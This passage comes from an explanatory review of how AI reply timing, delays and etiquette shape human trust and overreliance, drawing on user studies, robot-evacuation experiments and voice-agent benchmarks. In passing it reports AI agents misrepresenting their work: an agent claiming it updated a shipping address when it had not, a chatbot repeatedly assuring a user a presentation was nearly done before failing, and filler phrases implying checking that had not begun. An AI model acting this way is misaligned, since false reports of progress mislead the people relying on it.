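Speed leaves people less time to check only if the system sets the pace. This can happen in spoken conversation, where a listener who stops to think creates an awkward silence, or with an agent that starts the next step before the user has read the last one. Tan and colleagues describe work on entrainment in which very short waits rushed people into errors, which fits this version of the view. A fast tool can also create time pressure indirectly, if an employer sees how quickly it works and doubles each person's caseload. Slowing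 down the replies wouldn't remove that pressure.

### Fast tools that make many mistakes

In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) asked 508 people to complete paint-by-numbers pictures of 225 cells as fast as they could. People could fill in the colors by hand or use a tool that stood in for generative AI. The experiment varied the wait for the tool from 0 to 210 seconds and the share of cells it got wrong from 0 to 75 percent. People had to correct every mistake before they could finish.

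After trying both methods, participants stated the longest wait they would accept at a given error rate and the highest error rate they would accept for a given wait. Qiao and colleagues compared these answers with each person's actual break-even point. One participant needed 180 seconds to fill in a picture by hand and 50 seconds to correct the tool's mistakes, so the tool would have saved time with any wait under 130 seconds, but this participant would accept at most 45.

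Such impatience was common when the tool was moderately good. When asked how long they would wait, people tended to reject a tool that had an error rate of 5 to 15 percent and took 25 to 100 seconds, even though it would have saved them time. They also tended to accept what Qiao and colleagues call a "dumb but fast" tool, which got 50 to 75 percent of cells wrong but took no more than 25 seconds, even though it would not have saved them time.

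This is weaker evidence that speed makes people miss errors than it appears to be. *Overreliance* here means using the tool when working by hand would have been quicker. Participants could not leave a wrong cell in the picture, and they knew the tool's error rate in advance, so they had no false belief about its reliability. They seem to have misjudged how long the corrections would take. One participant explained that "Half full is easier than starting from scratch". A programmer who gets a full page of faulty code in two seconds may make the same mistake.

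People also overused "smart but slow" tools, which made few errors but took two minutes or more to respond, so the problem wasn't specific to speed. People seem to have given a tool too much credit for being either very fast or very accurate.

The questions may have produced some of this pattern. Someone who would never use a tool with 75 percent errors could hardly give a longest acceptable wait of less than zero seconds, and an answer of zero seems to count as choosing to use the tool when there is no wait. Similarly, someone who would never wait 210 seconds could not give an acceptable error rate below zero. Both kinds of overreliance appeared at these extremes. When Qiao and colleagues instead fixed the wait at under 30 seconds and asked about errors, people were too reluctant to use the tool at almost every error rate. Whether people seemed too willing or too reluctant to use a fast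 tool therefore depended on which question they were asked.

### Making people think before they accept

If speed causes overreliance by leaving people no time to think, then giving them that time should reduce it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* using *cognitive forcing functions*. The term comes from medicine and refers to measures that interrupt a quick judgment and make people reason about it, such as a checklist or a time-out before a diagnosis.

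The analysis covered 199 participants, who saw pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, in one case with a note when the AI was unsure. In the first of three forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they gave their own answer first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while they were shown a message that the AI was processing the image.

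The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove.

| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance but didn't remove it. When the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people lost some of the benefit of right advice. When the AI was right, correct choices seem to have fallen from roughly 72 to 67 percent. This drop was smaller than the change for wrong advice, so participants seem to have become somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious.

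The 30-second wait is the design most relevant to timing. Participants could see the meal throughout, and Buçinca and colleagues expected them to form their own answer and then compare it with the AI's. Under the checking rule, a person who thinks during the wait gives up almost nothing, because there is little else to do. But the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, and the percentages above combine them, so those percentages don't show how well the wait works alone.

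The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the view that people take a wait as a sign of thought. On that view, a message saying that the AI is processing an image should make its suggestion more convincing, much as the display of work did on Buell and Norton's travel site. Yet people in the forcing designs relied on wrong suggestions less. Both effects could be real, since a wait may raise people's opinion of a system when they can only watch the screen, but reduce their reliance on it when they have something to work on in the meantime. Tan and colleagues' participants waited up to 20 seconds for a slogan or some advice. They could have used the time to think of their own, but the task didn't require it.

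Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who trusted the AI more and wanted to use it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that tunes its product by user ratings could therefore easily remove the pauses that help people catch mistakes.

The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured as *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition got the whole substitution right 2 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 11 percent with the forcing designs. For the others, the change from 3 to 6 percent wasn't significant. But both groups got better at picking the ingredient to remove.

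### Interruptions and manners

A system can also interrupt people at the wrong moment, which was largely Miller's original complaint in 2000. He said that many adaptive interfaces behaved like small children, disrupting people's work to show off what they could do, and argued that they should learn some etiquette.

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, applied the idea to machines with few human features. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, worked in a flight simulation with automation that advised them about engine faults and was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. The automation was also either polite, meaning it was patient and didn't interrupt, or rude, meaning it interrupted people and hurried them. Guyton (2021) reports in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, a master's thesis at Clemson University,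 that people performed nearly as well with polite automation that was 60 percent reliable as with rude automation that was 80 percent reliable, and that they trusted the polite automation more.

Etiquette in this experiment mostly meant timing rather than speed, since a patient system is, if anything, slower to offer its advice. The result fits the attention account quite well, because someone interrupted mid-diagnosis has less attention left for judging the advice. But good manners made people perform better, so the result isn't evidence of overreliance. The higher trust is more worrying, because manners raised it without making the automation any more reliable. With 16 participants, "nearly as well" is also a rough comparison.

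Guyton's own experiment, with data from 204 students, had a quite different result. Participants had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map, or the closest friendly and enemy units in a military version. An automated assistant listed possible pairs, and its calculations were right 60 or 80 percent of the time. After each attempt, the polite version of the assistant praised or consoled the student, while the rude version might say the student was wrong and had cost the company the fare. The rude version also marked failures with red and exclamation marks.

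Students with the rude version made more correct choices in the taxi task (68.9 against 64.3 percent), but there was no difference in the military task. When the assistant sorted the pairs from best to worst, they also reported relying on it more (59.8 out of 100, against 53 for the polite version). The published version of the study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, concludes that bad etiquette can increase both reliance and automation bias. The extra reliance improved performance when the assistant was at its most capable, which was when it sorted the pairs and got 80 percent right.

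The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Guyton's etiquette consisted only of wording, color and punctuation. The feedback also came after each choice, too late to interrupt it. Neither experiment shows what happens when the same polite advice arrives sooner.

Guyton's results may still be relevant to checking. Rude feedback made the task feel like more work to the students and made them less confident that they could do it without help. Under the checking rule, both effects should increase reliance, because checking takes more effort when a person is tired, and a person who doubts their own judgment expects checking to catch fewer errors. The students could therefore have relied more on the rude assistant without thinking any better of it.

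## The view that performance and circumstances matter more than timing

Skeptics about timing think people trust a machine mainly because of how well it works. When people trust it too much, the cause is usually the situation, such as an emergency or a job they couldn't do without the machine. Skeptics can point out that many of the timing effects described so far are small, or concern liking more than trust. In Tan and colleagues' study, waits made no detectable difference to trust ratings, and in Weiss and colleagues' study, viewers found a robot about equally trustworthy whatever its timing.

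### Meta-analyses of trust in robots

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined the research on what makes people trust robots. It separated a robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, from its attributes, such as its personality, human-likeness and how close it is to the person. The table gives the average effects on trust, with the number of studies in brackets.

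| | Correlation, r | Effect in experiments, d |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Task and surroundings | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

The correlations support the skeptics. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to a difference in standard deviations by the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so the correlation of 0.34 for performance becomes about 0.72 and the 0.03 for attributes becomes 0.06. The correlational and experimental results are therefore similar for performance but not for attributes. Experiments are better evidence of what causes trust, and in experiments attributes had a fairly large effect, almost the same size as the 0.48 that Rennung and Göritz found for synchrony. The larger effect for performance than for attributes in the last column also depends on only two studies.

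Timing is hard to place in this table because a prompt robot might seem to have a pleasant manner, which is an attribute, or to work well, which is performance.

A bigger problem for the skeptics is that these figures measure trust rather than overtrust. Someone who trusts a reliable robot more than an unreliable one is well calibrated, so a large effect of performance is desirable. Nearly all the studies also measured trust with a single questionnaire after one interaction, so they provide little evidence about reliance.

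### The robot in the smoke

The most striking evidence for this view comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), in which 26 people followed a robot to a conference room and, a few minutes later, had to decide whether to follow it during a staged fire. The robot was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and it had guided half of the participants badly on the way to the room.

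Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that a hidden researcher controlled the robot. When it guided badly, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before entering the right one. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its white arms pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had come in through.

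All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

The researchers then tried worse failures on other volunteers. In one version, an experimenter told them that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the fire. Most people in that version still didn't leave the way they had come in, but only some of them went toward the dark room.

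People followed a robot that had driven in circles, so they can overtrust a machine without good timing. The result counts almost as much against the claim that performance drives trust, because everyone followed the robot in both groups, despite its poor performance in one. This also means that better timing couldn't have raised the figure, so the experiment shows that good timing isn't necessary for overtrust, but not that it has no effect. The sample was also small, and 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75 percent.

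That leaves the circumstances. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure whom people were more willing to obey under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) lists other possibilities they raised. Participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last is quite plausible, because the researchers had told participants that the experiment was testing the robot's ability to guide people. Most participants were also college students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

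Following the robot may have been reasonable. The smoke was in the hallway that participants had come in by, and a robot built for emergencies could well know a better way out. This is a weaker justification for the people who went toward the dark room.

### When poor performance does reduce trust

The same group got a very different result in a virtual maze, where self-reported trust in a robot guide fell by 53 percent when the robot performed badly. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people recruited online find their way out of two simulated offices, with a robot guide if they wanted one. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one either took a roundabout 90-second route or stopped in a corner with no exit. People who reported trusting the robot were much more likely to use it.

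In the maze, people judged the robot on the job it was about to do again. In the building, they had seen it fail on an ordinary walk to a meeting room and then met it in a fire, and they may have thought emergencies were its real job. The evacuation researchers wrote that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot". The only way they found to stop people from following it was to have it make errors during the emergency. Performance seems to matter most when people see a failure in the same task, shortly before they decide.

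Another experiment suggests that the moment of decision is important. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) describe a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, in which a robot made a mistake and then apologized, promised to do better or gave people a reason to trust it. All three responses could restore trust if the robot waited until it next needed people to trust it, but not if it responded straight after the mistake, so timing had an effect but promptness didn't help.

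Explanations matter as well. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot's directions against the movement of a crowd if the robot explained them.

### Seeming human and seeming intelligent

If good timing leads to trust by making a machine seem human, then machines that seem more human should get more trust. *Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. In the study, 106 students watched videos of a hand pointing at one of two boxes. A toy then appeared from one of the boxes. Each student saw either a human hand, a robot hand with five fingers or a three-fingered gripper. An eye tracker recorded which box the students looked at while waiting for the toy.

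Students rated the human hand much more human-like than the five-fingered robot hand (3.08 versus 2.13 out of 5), but trusted the robot hand more. Across all three hands, students who found a hand more likable and intelligent trusted it more. Once Merwin and colleagues accounted for those two ratings, how human-like or alive a hand seemed didn't predict trust.

This result supports the skeptics less than it first seems to. The first of the four views is that people take good timing as a sign of understanding, and perceived intelligence is one of the two qualities that did predict trust. Lehmann and colleagues' viewers rated a robot higher on both qualities when it followed an actor's hands. But Merwin and colleagues didn't vary timing, and the same students gave all the ratings in one sitting, so a student's good overall impression could have raised all of their scores.

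Trust ratings also didn't predict whether students used the hint. With the human hand and the five-fingered robot hand, students looked longer at the box the hand had pointed to, even though the toy was equally likely to appear from either box. With the gripper, the difference wasn't significant. This is a very mild form of reliance, since there was no penalty for looking at the wrong box.

### People who use AI without trusting it

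Some regular chatbot users deny that trust has much to do with their use of AI. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, through video diaries and long interviews in their homes and offices. They define *agency* as people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Users who felt that AI had increased their agency tended to keep using it even after serious errors.

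One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. After several assurances that the work was nearly finished, the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She was furious and made the presentation herself, but she didn't consider giving up the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that such users were weighing the benefits of AI against the possible consequences of an error, more than deciding whether to trust it. One salesman said he accepts a small chance of a wrong answer if the consequences are minor, which is close to the rule for when a check is worth the time.

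If this is right, some of what looks like overtrust is a deliberate gamble. But people who say they don't trust a system may still rely on it too much. A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and used a key figure it had made up, which he didn't notice until much later. He laughed this off, saying "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Similarly, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment rated a chatbot as unreliable and were then persuaded by it.

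People could rely more on a fast system because it saves them time, without drawing any conclusion about its competence. Some users thought AI increased their agency mainly by getting tasks done sooner, and one said it gave her time for two-hour lunches with colleagues. However, these users valued finishing a whole task sooner, not a shorter pause before the reply.

The interviews also suggest that users' characteristics matter more than Hancock and colleagues' near-zero figures imply. Users who doubted their own judgment often deferred more to AI. One woman kept revising her work emails with ChatGPT because she believed anything it wrote was much better than her own writing.

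The interviews record people's own explanations of their behavior, and daily users are an unusually keen group. Google funded the research, and several of the researchers work there. The interviews are good evidence that people can keep using a chatbot they know to be unreliable, but they can't show how much timing contributes.

### Does experience remove the effect of timing?

Skeptics might also expect timing to matter only while a technology is new. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) tested whether experience makes a difference in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*. In their laboratory, 202 students asked a chatbot for a cheaper mobile phone plan. It replied either within about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The students then rated its *social presence*, the feeling of human contact it gave them, from 1 to 7.

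| | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

The delay made the chatbot seem more personal to novices and less personal to experienced users. Gnewuch and colleagues attribute this to novices comparing a chatbot with a person typing, who can't answer instantly, and experienced users comparing it with other chatbots, which usually answered instantly at the time. This fits the idea that people judge a wait against the one they expected, though the experiment didn't measure expectations. The students had also chosen whether to use chatbots before the experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

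Experience therefore reversed the effect of the delay without removing it. But the consequences were small. Novices' intention to use the chatbot was 4.20 out of 7 with instant replies and 4.34 with delayed ones, while experienced users' was 4.66 with instant replies and 4.58 with delayed ones. The experiment didn't measure trust. It is harder for skeptics to dismiss a 1999 experiment by Moon, cited by Gnewuch and colleagues, in which medium response times were more persuasive than instant or long ones.

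Other results also count against the idea that timing effects fade with familiarity. In Efendić and colleagues' research, the penalty for slow football predictions grew over 12 matches. Tan and colleagues' participants all used AI assistants regularly but still found replies less thoughtful after a two-second wait than after a longer one. But 12 predictions or three chatbot tasks provide very little experience compared with months of daily use. Gnewuch and colleagues, who studied conversations of about five minutes, call for studies that follow the same people for longer. Expectations may also have changed since their experiment, because users of "thinking" chatbots are now accustomed to waiting.

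### Errors that people can't see

The main reply to the skeptics is that performance can guide trust only if people can see it. If users can't tell whether an answer is right, they have to judge it by something else. Everett, Claessens and colleagues make a related point in a review of trust in AI. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness and describe trust as something people infer.

People don't always recognize when a robot has failed. Before their maze experiment, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tried out several kinds of bad guidance. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall close to the exit, and people didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped these versions and kept two failures that people could recognize. The 53 percent fall in trust is therefore a response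 to obvious failures, and people might have kept trusting a robot that failed less obviously.

A chatbot's mistakes are often less obvious than a robot getting stuck against a wall. A German lawyer in Beacock and colleagues' study said that AI can present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct. If she judged two assistants only by the errors she noticed, she could misjudge which one was more accurate.

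| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those errors she notices | 90% | 30% |
| Answers she knows to be wrong | 9% | 6% |

She would trust B more, although it is wrong twice as often. This overtrust comes entirely from the performance she sees, so hidden errors don't prove that timing matters. Timing could still matter when errors are hidden, because a user who can't judge the answers has more reason to go by other cues, including how quickly the answers came.

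*A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction* recommends that researchers who want to build trust improve robots' performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. Timing should also have the most influence in those situations, if people use it to fill gaps in what they know. Efendić and colleagues' betting experiment offers a little evidence that they do, because the Americans, who knew less about the league, preferred quick predictions more strongly. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar medicine is probably in a similar position.

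## What a machine's timing reveals about its understanding

Judging an answer by its timing is a mistake only if timing is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, and the views disagree about whether it is. People are wrong to take a quick reply as a sign of understanding only if machines can reply quickly without understanding, and wrong to take a wait as a sign of thought only if waits often have other causes. The view that speed discourages checking doesn't depend on how good a guide timing is, since a rushed person can miss an error either way.

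### How machines time their replies

The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is a silence timer, which treats the turn as over once the user has been quiet for a set time. It needs no information about what the user said. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice systems, three of which used a half-second timer. One of the three was a *cascade*, a system that chains speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. The cascade started talking in all 30 of the 1.5-second pauses inserted in the middle of sentences. A longer timer would prevent this but would also delay every reply.

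Other systems try to predict the end of a turn. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes detectors that use the meaning of the words to judge whether an utterance is complete, and robots that combine predictions from wording with predictions from sound. "I'd like to fly to" is unfinished, however long the pause after it. Recognizing this takes some processing of language, but much less than answering a question does. A listener who knows nothing about medicines can still tell that "Can I drink with this medicine?" is a complete question.

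A system can also start speaking before it has an answer. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a design in which a fast front end says "Let me pull that up" before the back end starts the lookup, so the phrase would come just as quickly if the lookup failed.

Full-duplex models don't need a separate step to decide that the user has finished. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi, an open model that many researchers use, takes in the latest sound from the user and produces the next piece of its own output, which is silence when it isn't speaking. Its theoretical delay is about 160 milliseconds, slightly shorter than the typical gap between turns in human conversation.

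Such a model learns its timing along with its words, but developers can change the timing separately. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Riera, Brusco and colleagues, 2026) made Moshi speak sooner by subtracting a constant from its score for staying silent, which gave the model no new information. Training data can change timing too. *DUPLEXGEN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked people when an assistant should speak in settings such as tutoring and negotiation, then used their answers to generate training dialogues that taught a model different timing for different settings.

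### A latency budget

The table traces a hypothetical question through a cascade, from when the user stops speaking to when a reply reaches them. It compares a version in which each stage finishes before the next one starts with a version in which each stage passes on the first usable piece.

| Stage | Finishes first | Passes on the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Timer confirms that the user has stopped | 500 ms | 500 ms |
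| Speech recognition completes the transcript | 200 ms | 50 ms |
| Language model writes the answer, or its first phrase | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Speech synthesis produces the sound | 1,000 ms | 150 ms |
| Network and playback | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | 3,350 ms | 1,250 ms |

The faster version uses the same language model and gives the same answer, but replies 2.1 seconds sooner. Predicting the end of the turn could cut the first stage to 100 milliseconds and the total to 850 milliseconds. A recorded "let me check" skips the three middle stages and, with a good prediction, could start after 250 milliseconds, close to human speed, whatever the user had asked.

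Working out what to say takes only 400 of the 1,250 milliseconds. A user who notices that a reply came sooner than usual can't tell which stage took less time.

The faster total is close to the 1.2 seconds that He and colleagues allowed for their simulated cascade (0.5 for the timer and 0.7 for everything else). Harder tasks can take far longer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on requests that required tools, such as searching for a flight and then booking it. Its cascade took 8.8 seconds to say its first word and 10.1 seconds to give the answer, even though the tools were simulated and returned results instantly.

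### What a prompt reply is worth as evidence

Between people, a short gap is informative because it's hard to produce without listening. Bayes' rule shows how much it should change a listener's mind:

odds of understanding after the reply = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that someone who understood a question replies promptly, divided by the chance that someone who didn't understand it does. If, for example, those chances are 80 percent and 30 percent, the ratio is about 2.7. A listener who starts with even odds that the other person understood should move to 2.7 to 1 after a prompt reply, which is a probability of about 73 percent.

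If a machine replies promptly 95 percent of the time whether or not it has understood, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a prompt reply should not change a user's estimate of whether it understood.

A prompt reply can even be a bad sign. If a machine looks things up only when it handles a request properly, its good replies will be slower than its bad ones. The table adds a machine of this kind, again with invented numbers and even odds at the start.

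| Who replies | Prompt if it understood | Prompt if it didn't | Chance it understood, after a prompt reply | Chance it understood, after a slow reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| A machine with a fixed pace | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| A machine that pauses to look things up | 40% | 80% | 33% | 75% |

In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) examine a related question, whether the timing of a reply depends on what the speaker wants. Human annotators, with some help from a language model, judged what speakers in recorded conversations wanted. People replied within a second 78 percent of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, 12 percent when the remark called for reflection, and 7 percent when a question was rhetorical.

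Moshi replied within a second in 95 to 97 percent of cases, whatever the speaker wanted. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, meaning that its speed gave almost no information about the kind of remark it was responding to. The more cautious models replied that quickly in 62 to 76 percent of cases. These figures don't measure whether the replies were correct, but a fast reply is hardly evidence that a machine has understood a question if it would have replied just as fast to a rhetorical one.

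Prompt replies may also depend more on the user than on the machine. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations between pairs of full-duplex models. The partner accounted for 65 percent of the variation in how often a model took its turn when the partner finished, while the model itself accounted for 74 percent of the variation in how often it cut into the partner's pauses. If the same is true with human partners, someone who ends questions clearly may get well-timed replies from quite different systems.

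These ratios concern whether a single reply shows that a particular system understood a question. Timing could still help people choose between systems if developers who time replies well also tend to build systems that answer correctly.

### Timing and task success in current systems

In August and September 2026, He and colleagues tested the same seven systems on timing and on 50 spoken tasks. The timing tests included pauses, interruptions and backchannels such as "mm-hm". The spoken tasks included logic questions and counting down to a cue word.

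| System | Timing tests passed | Spoken tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 86% | 68% |
| Gemini Live | 77% | 72% |
| GPT-Realtime | 70% | 70% |
| PersonaPlex | 68% | 18% |
| Freeze-Omni | 57% | 8% |
| Cascade | 49% | 76% |
| Moshi | 41% | 6% |

Among the full-duplex systems, those with better timing tended to get more tasks right, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two scores. Including the cascade lowers the correlation to 0.36, because the cascade had the highest task score but the second-worst timing.

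The figure of 0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from the gap between three commercial systems and three open models that people can run themselves. Among the commercial systems, the one with the best timing had the lowest task score, although the difference was too small to be meaningful. The timing and task scores also overlap, because three of the five kinds of spoken task depended partly on when the system spoke. PersonaPlex, an open model from Nvidia, passed about a quarter as many tasks as GPT-Realtime, a difference that their nearly equal timing scores would not have revealed.

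The gap is even wider in *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), which tested five commercial voice agents on simulated calls about banking, insurance, travel and other matters. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic scored 0.57 out of 1 for turn-taking but completed only about 1 percent of its tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the worst turn-taking score of the five, 0.39, but completed 40 percent. Bhosale and colleagues explain that Gemini scored badly because it paused to use its tools, while Nova usually did less work than the task required. This resembles the last row of the invented table, in which a pause is the better sign.

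*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from three companies on 278 customer-service tasks. OpenAI's agent replied in 0.9 seconds on average and responded to practically everything the caller said, but it completed only 35 percent of the tasks when the calls had realistic noise, accents and interruptions. xAI's agent interrupted callers far more than the others, about 84 times per 100 turns, and completed slightly more tasks, at 38 percent. In one call, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address", which fitted the request perfectly, but it hadn't changed anything.

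These scores go out of date quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice*, a web page from the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026. This progress makes good timing less dangerous as a cue because fewer well-timed answers are wrong, but it makes timing no more useful for identifying the wrong ones.

The relationship also depends on which aspect of timing a benchmark measures. Lin and colleagues tested six systems on 100 recordings of real people that included hesitations and changes of mind.

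| System | Tasks completed | Interrupted the user | Time to the answer | Opened with a filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 14% | 6.9 s | 17% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 19% | 4.3 s | 32% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 14% | 7.3 s | 9% |
| Cascade | 45% | 33% | 10.1 s | 27% |
| Grok | 43% | 26% | 6.7 s | 44% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 48% | 8.4 s | 88% |

Systems that interrupted less tended to complete more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Answering sooner was more weakly correlated with task completion, at 0.43. The comparison covered six systems, so even the larger correlation is only suggestive. It also conflicts with Ray and colleagues' results, in which the agent that interrupted most did best.

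Ultravox, for example, responded promptly by using fillers. It began speaking after 3.9 seconds, among the fastest, but didn't use a tool until 6.0 seconds, the slowest of all. A user would have heard something like "Let me check on that" about two seconds before any checking began.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 12 voice systems scored above 0.5 on both accuracy and conversation quality, which included turn-taking. This is weaker evidence that a system can do well on one and poorly on the other, because systems that did poorly on both would produce the same result.

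Good timing helps somewhat to distinguish the leading voice systems from the weakest open models. It helps little in choosing among commercial systems, and Nova's results show that one can have good timing and still get almost nothing done.

### Synchronization between two models

Full-duplex models might still seem to offer better evidence of understanding, because they process what they hear while deciding when to speak. Riera and colleagues looked for such evidence inside Moshi. Brain-imaging research had found that a listener's brain activity aligns with the speaker's, and that the alignment disappears when communication fails. To look for something similar in machines, the team connected two copies of Moshi so that each heard the other's output. The copies held 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, with one as a medical office's agent and the other as a client making an appointment.

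The researchers compared the models' internal activity with a measure called linear centered kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are frame-by-frame records of each model's activity. The numerator grows when the two vary together, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. On a clear line, alignment averaged about 0.5 when Riera and colleagues compared the same moments in both models. It fell to about 0.25 when they shifted one recording well away from the other in time, and adding noise to the line also weakened it.

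Riera and colleagues also trained a small network to predict, from one model's internal activity, when that model's conversation partner was about to stop speaking. The network did better than chance even when predicting nearly two seconds ahead. They consider that result optimistic, because all the conversations started from the same prompt and the network may have learned their general rhythm.

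So Moshi's timing seems to rest on more than detecting silence. Like a human listener, the model carries information about where its partner's speech is going. But some alignment is unsurprising between two copies of nearly the same model processing the same conversation. Riera and colleagues didn't test the models with people or check whether what the models said was correct. Moshi also passed only 3 of He and colleagues' 50 spoken tasks, so a model can anticipate the end of a question without being able to answer it.

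### When a well-timed reply does show processing

A reply that adjusts correctly to an interruption is much better evidence of understanding than a quick one. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks for a flight to New York, then changes it to Boston. A system that ignored the correction would almost never book Boston, so a Boston booking is very strong evidence that the system took the correction into account. Current systems often fail this test. GPT-Realtime completed 59 percent of the tasks in which users corrected themselves, and the cascade completed 18 percent.

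An agent's reaction to an interruption is strong evidence of understanding only if the content of its reply changes. An agent that falls silent may only have detected a sound. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) separated stopping from adapting in recordings of conversations where a listener offered the speaker a missing word, a correction or a question. The study replayed the listener's side to PersonaPlex and had it continue in place of the speaker. In 66 such cases, the human speakers took up what the listener offered while keeping their turn 68 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for PersonaPlex. PersonaPlex more often carried on as if nobody had spoken, which it did in 42 percent of cases. When one listener suggested a name that the speaker was trying to remember, PersonaPlex continued with a different name.

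A system can respond to what a speaker says without getting it right, and Lu and colleagues counted even a brief acknowledgment as adapting. When He and colleagues interrupted PersonaPlex with an unrelated request, it addressed the new request 93 percent of the time, yet it passed only 18 percent of their spoken tasks. A fitting response to an interruption is good evidence that a system has registered the topic, but much weaker evidence that its answer is correct.

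### Delays that carry no information

Some of the timing that users experience comes from the connection rather than the model. GPT-Live's servers record when it speaks, so He and colleagues could subtract the delay of about 1.5 seconds that the connection added. Without that delay, its score on the timing tests dropped from 86 to 56 percent. By the server's clock, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of 30 mid-sentence pauses and often began its answers before the user had finished. The connection delayed many of these early answers until after the user had stopped speaking, which a user might have taken for patience.

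Stored answers and busy servers also changed the timing on compar:IA without making the model any more or less likely to be right.

### Thinking time and accuracy

A wait is informative when the system is using the time to reason. In Ray and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, completed 85 percent of the tasks in text, compared with 54 percent for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. These are different models, so reasoning time probably explains only part of the gap. Fast systems can also perform well. In a simulated hotel-reception test in LiveKit's *Benchmarks*, Google's Gemma 4 31B had the fastest response times and still passed 82 percent of the scenarios.

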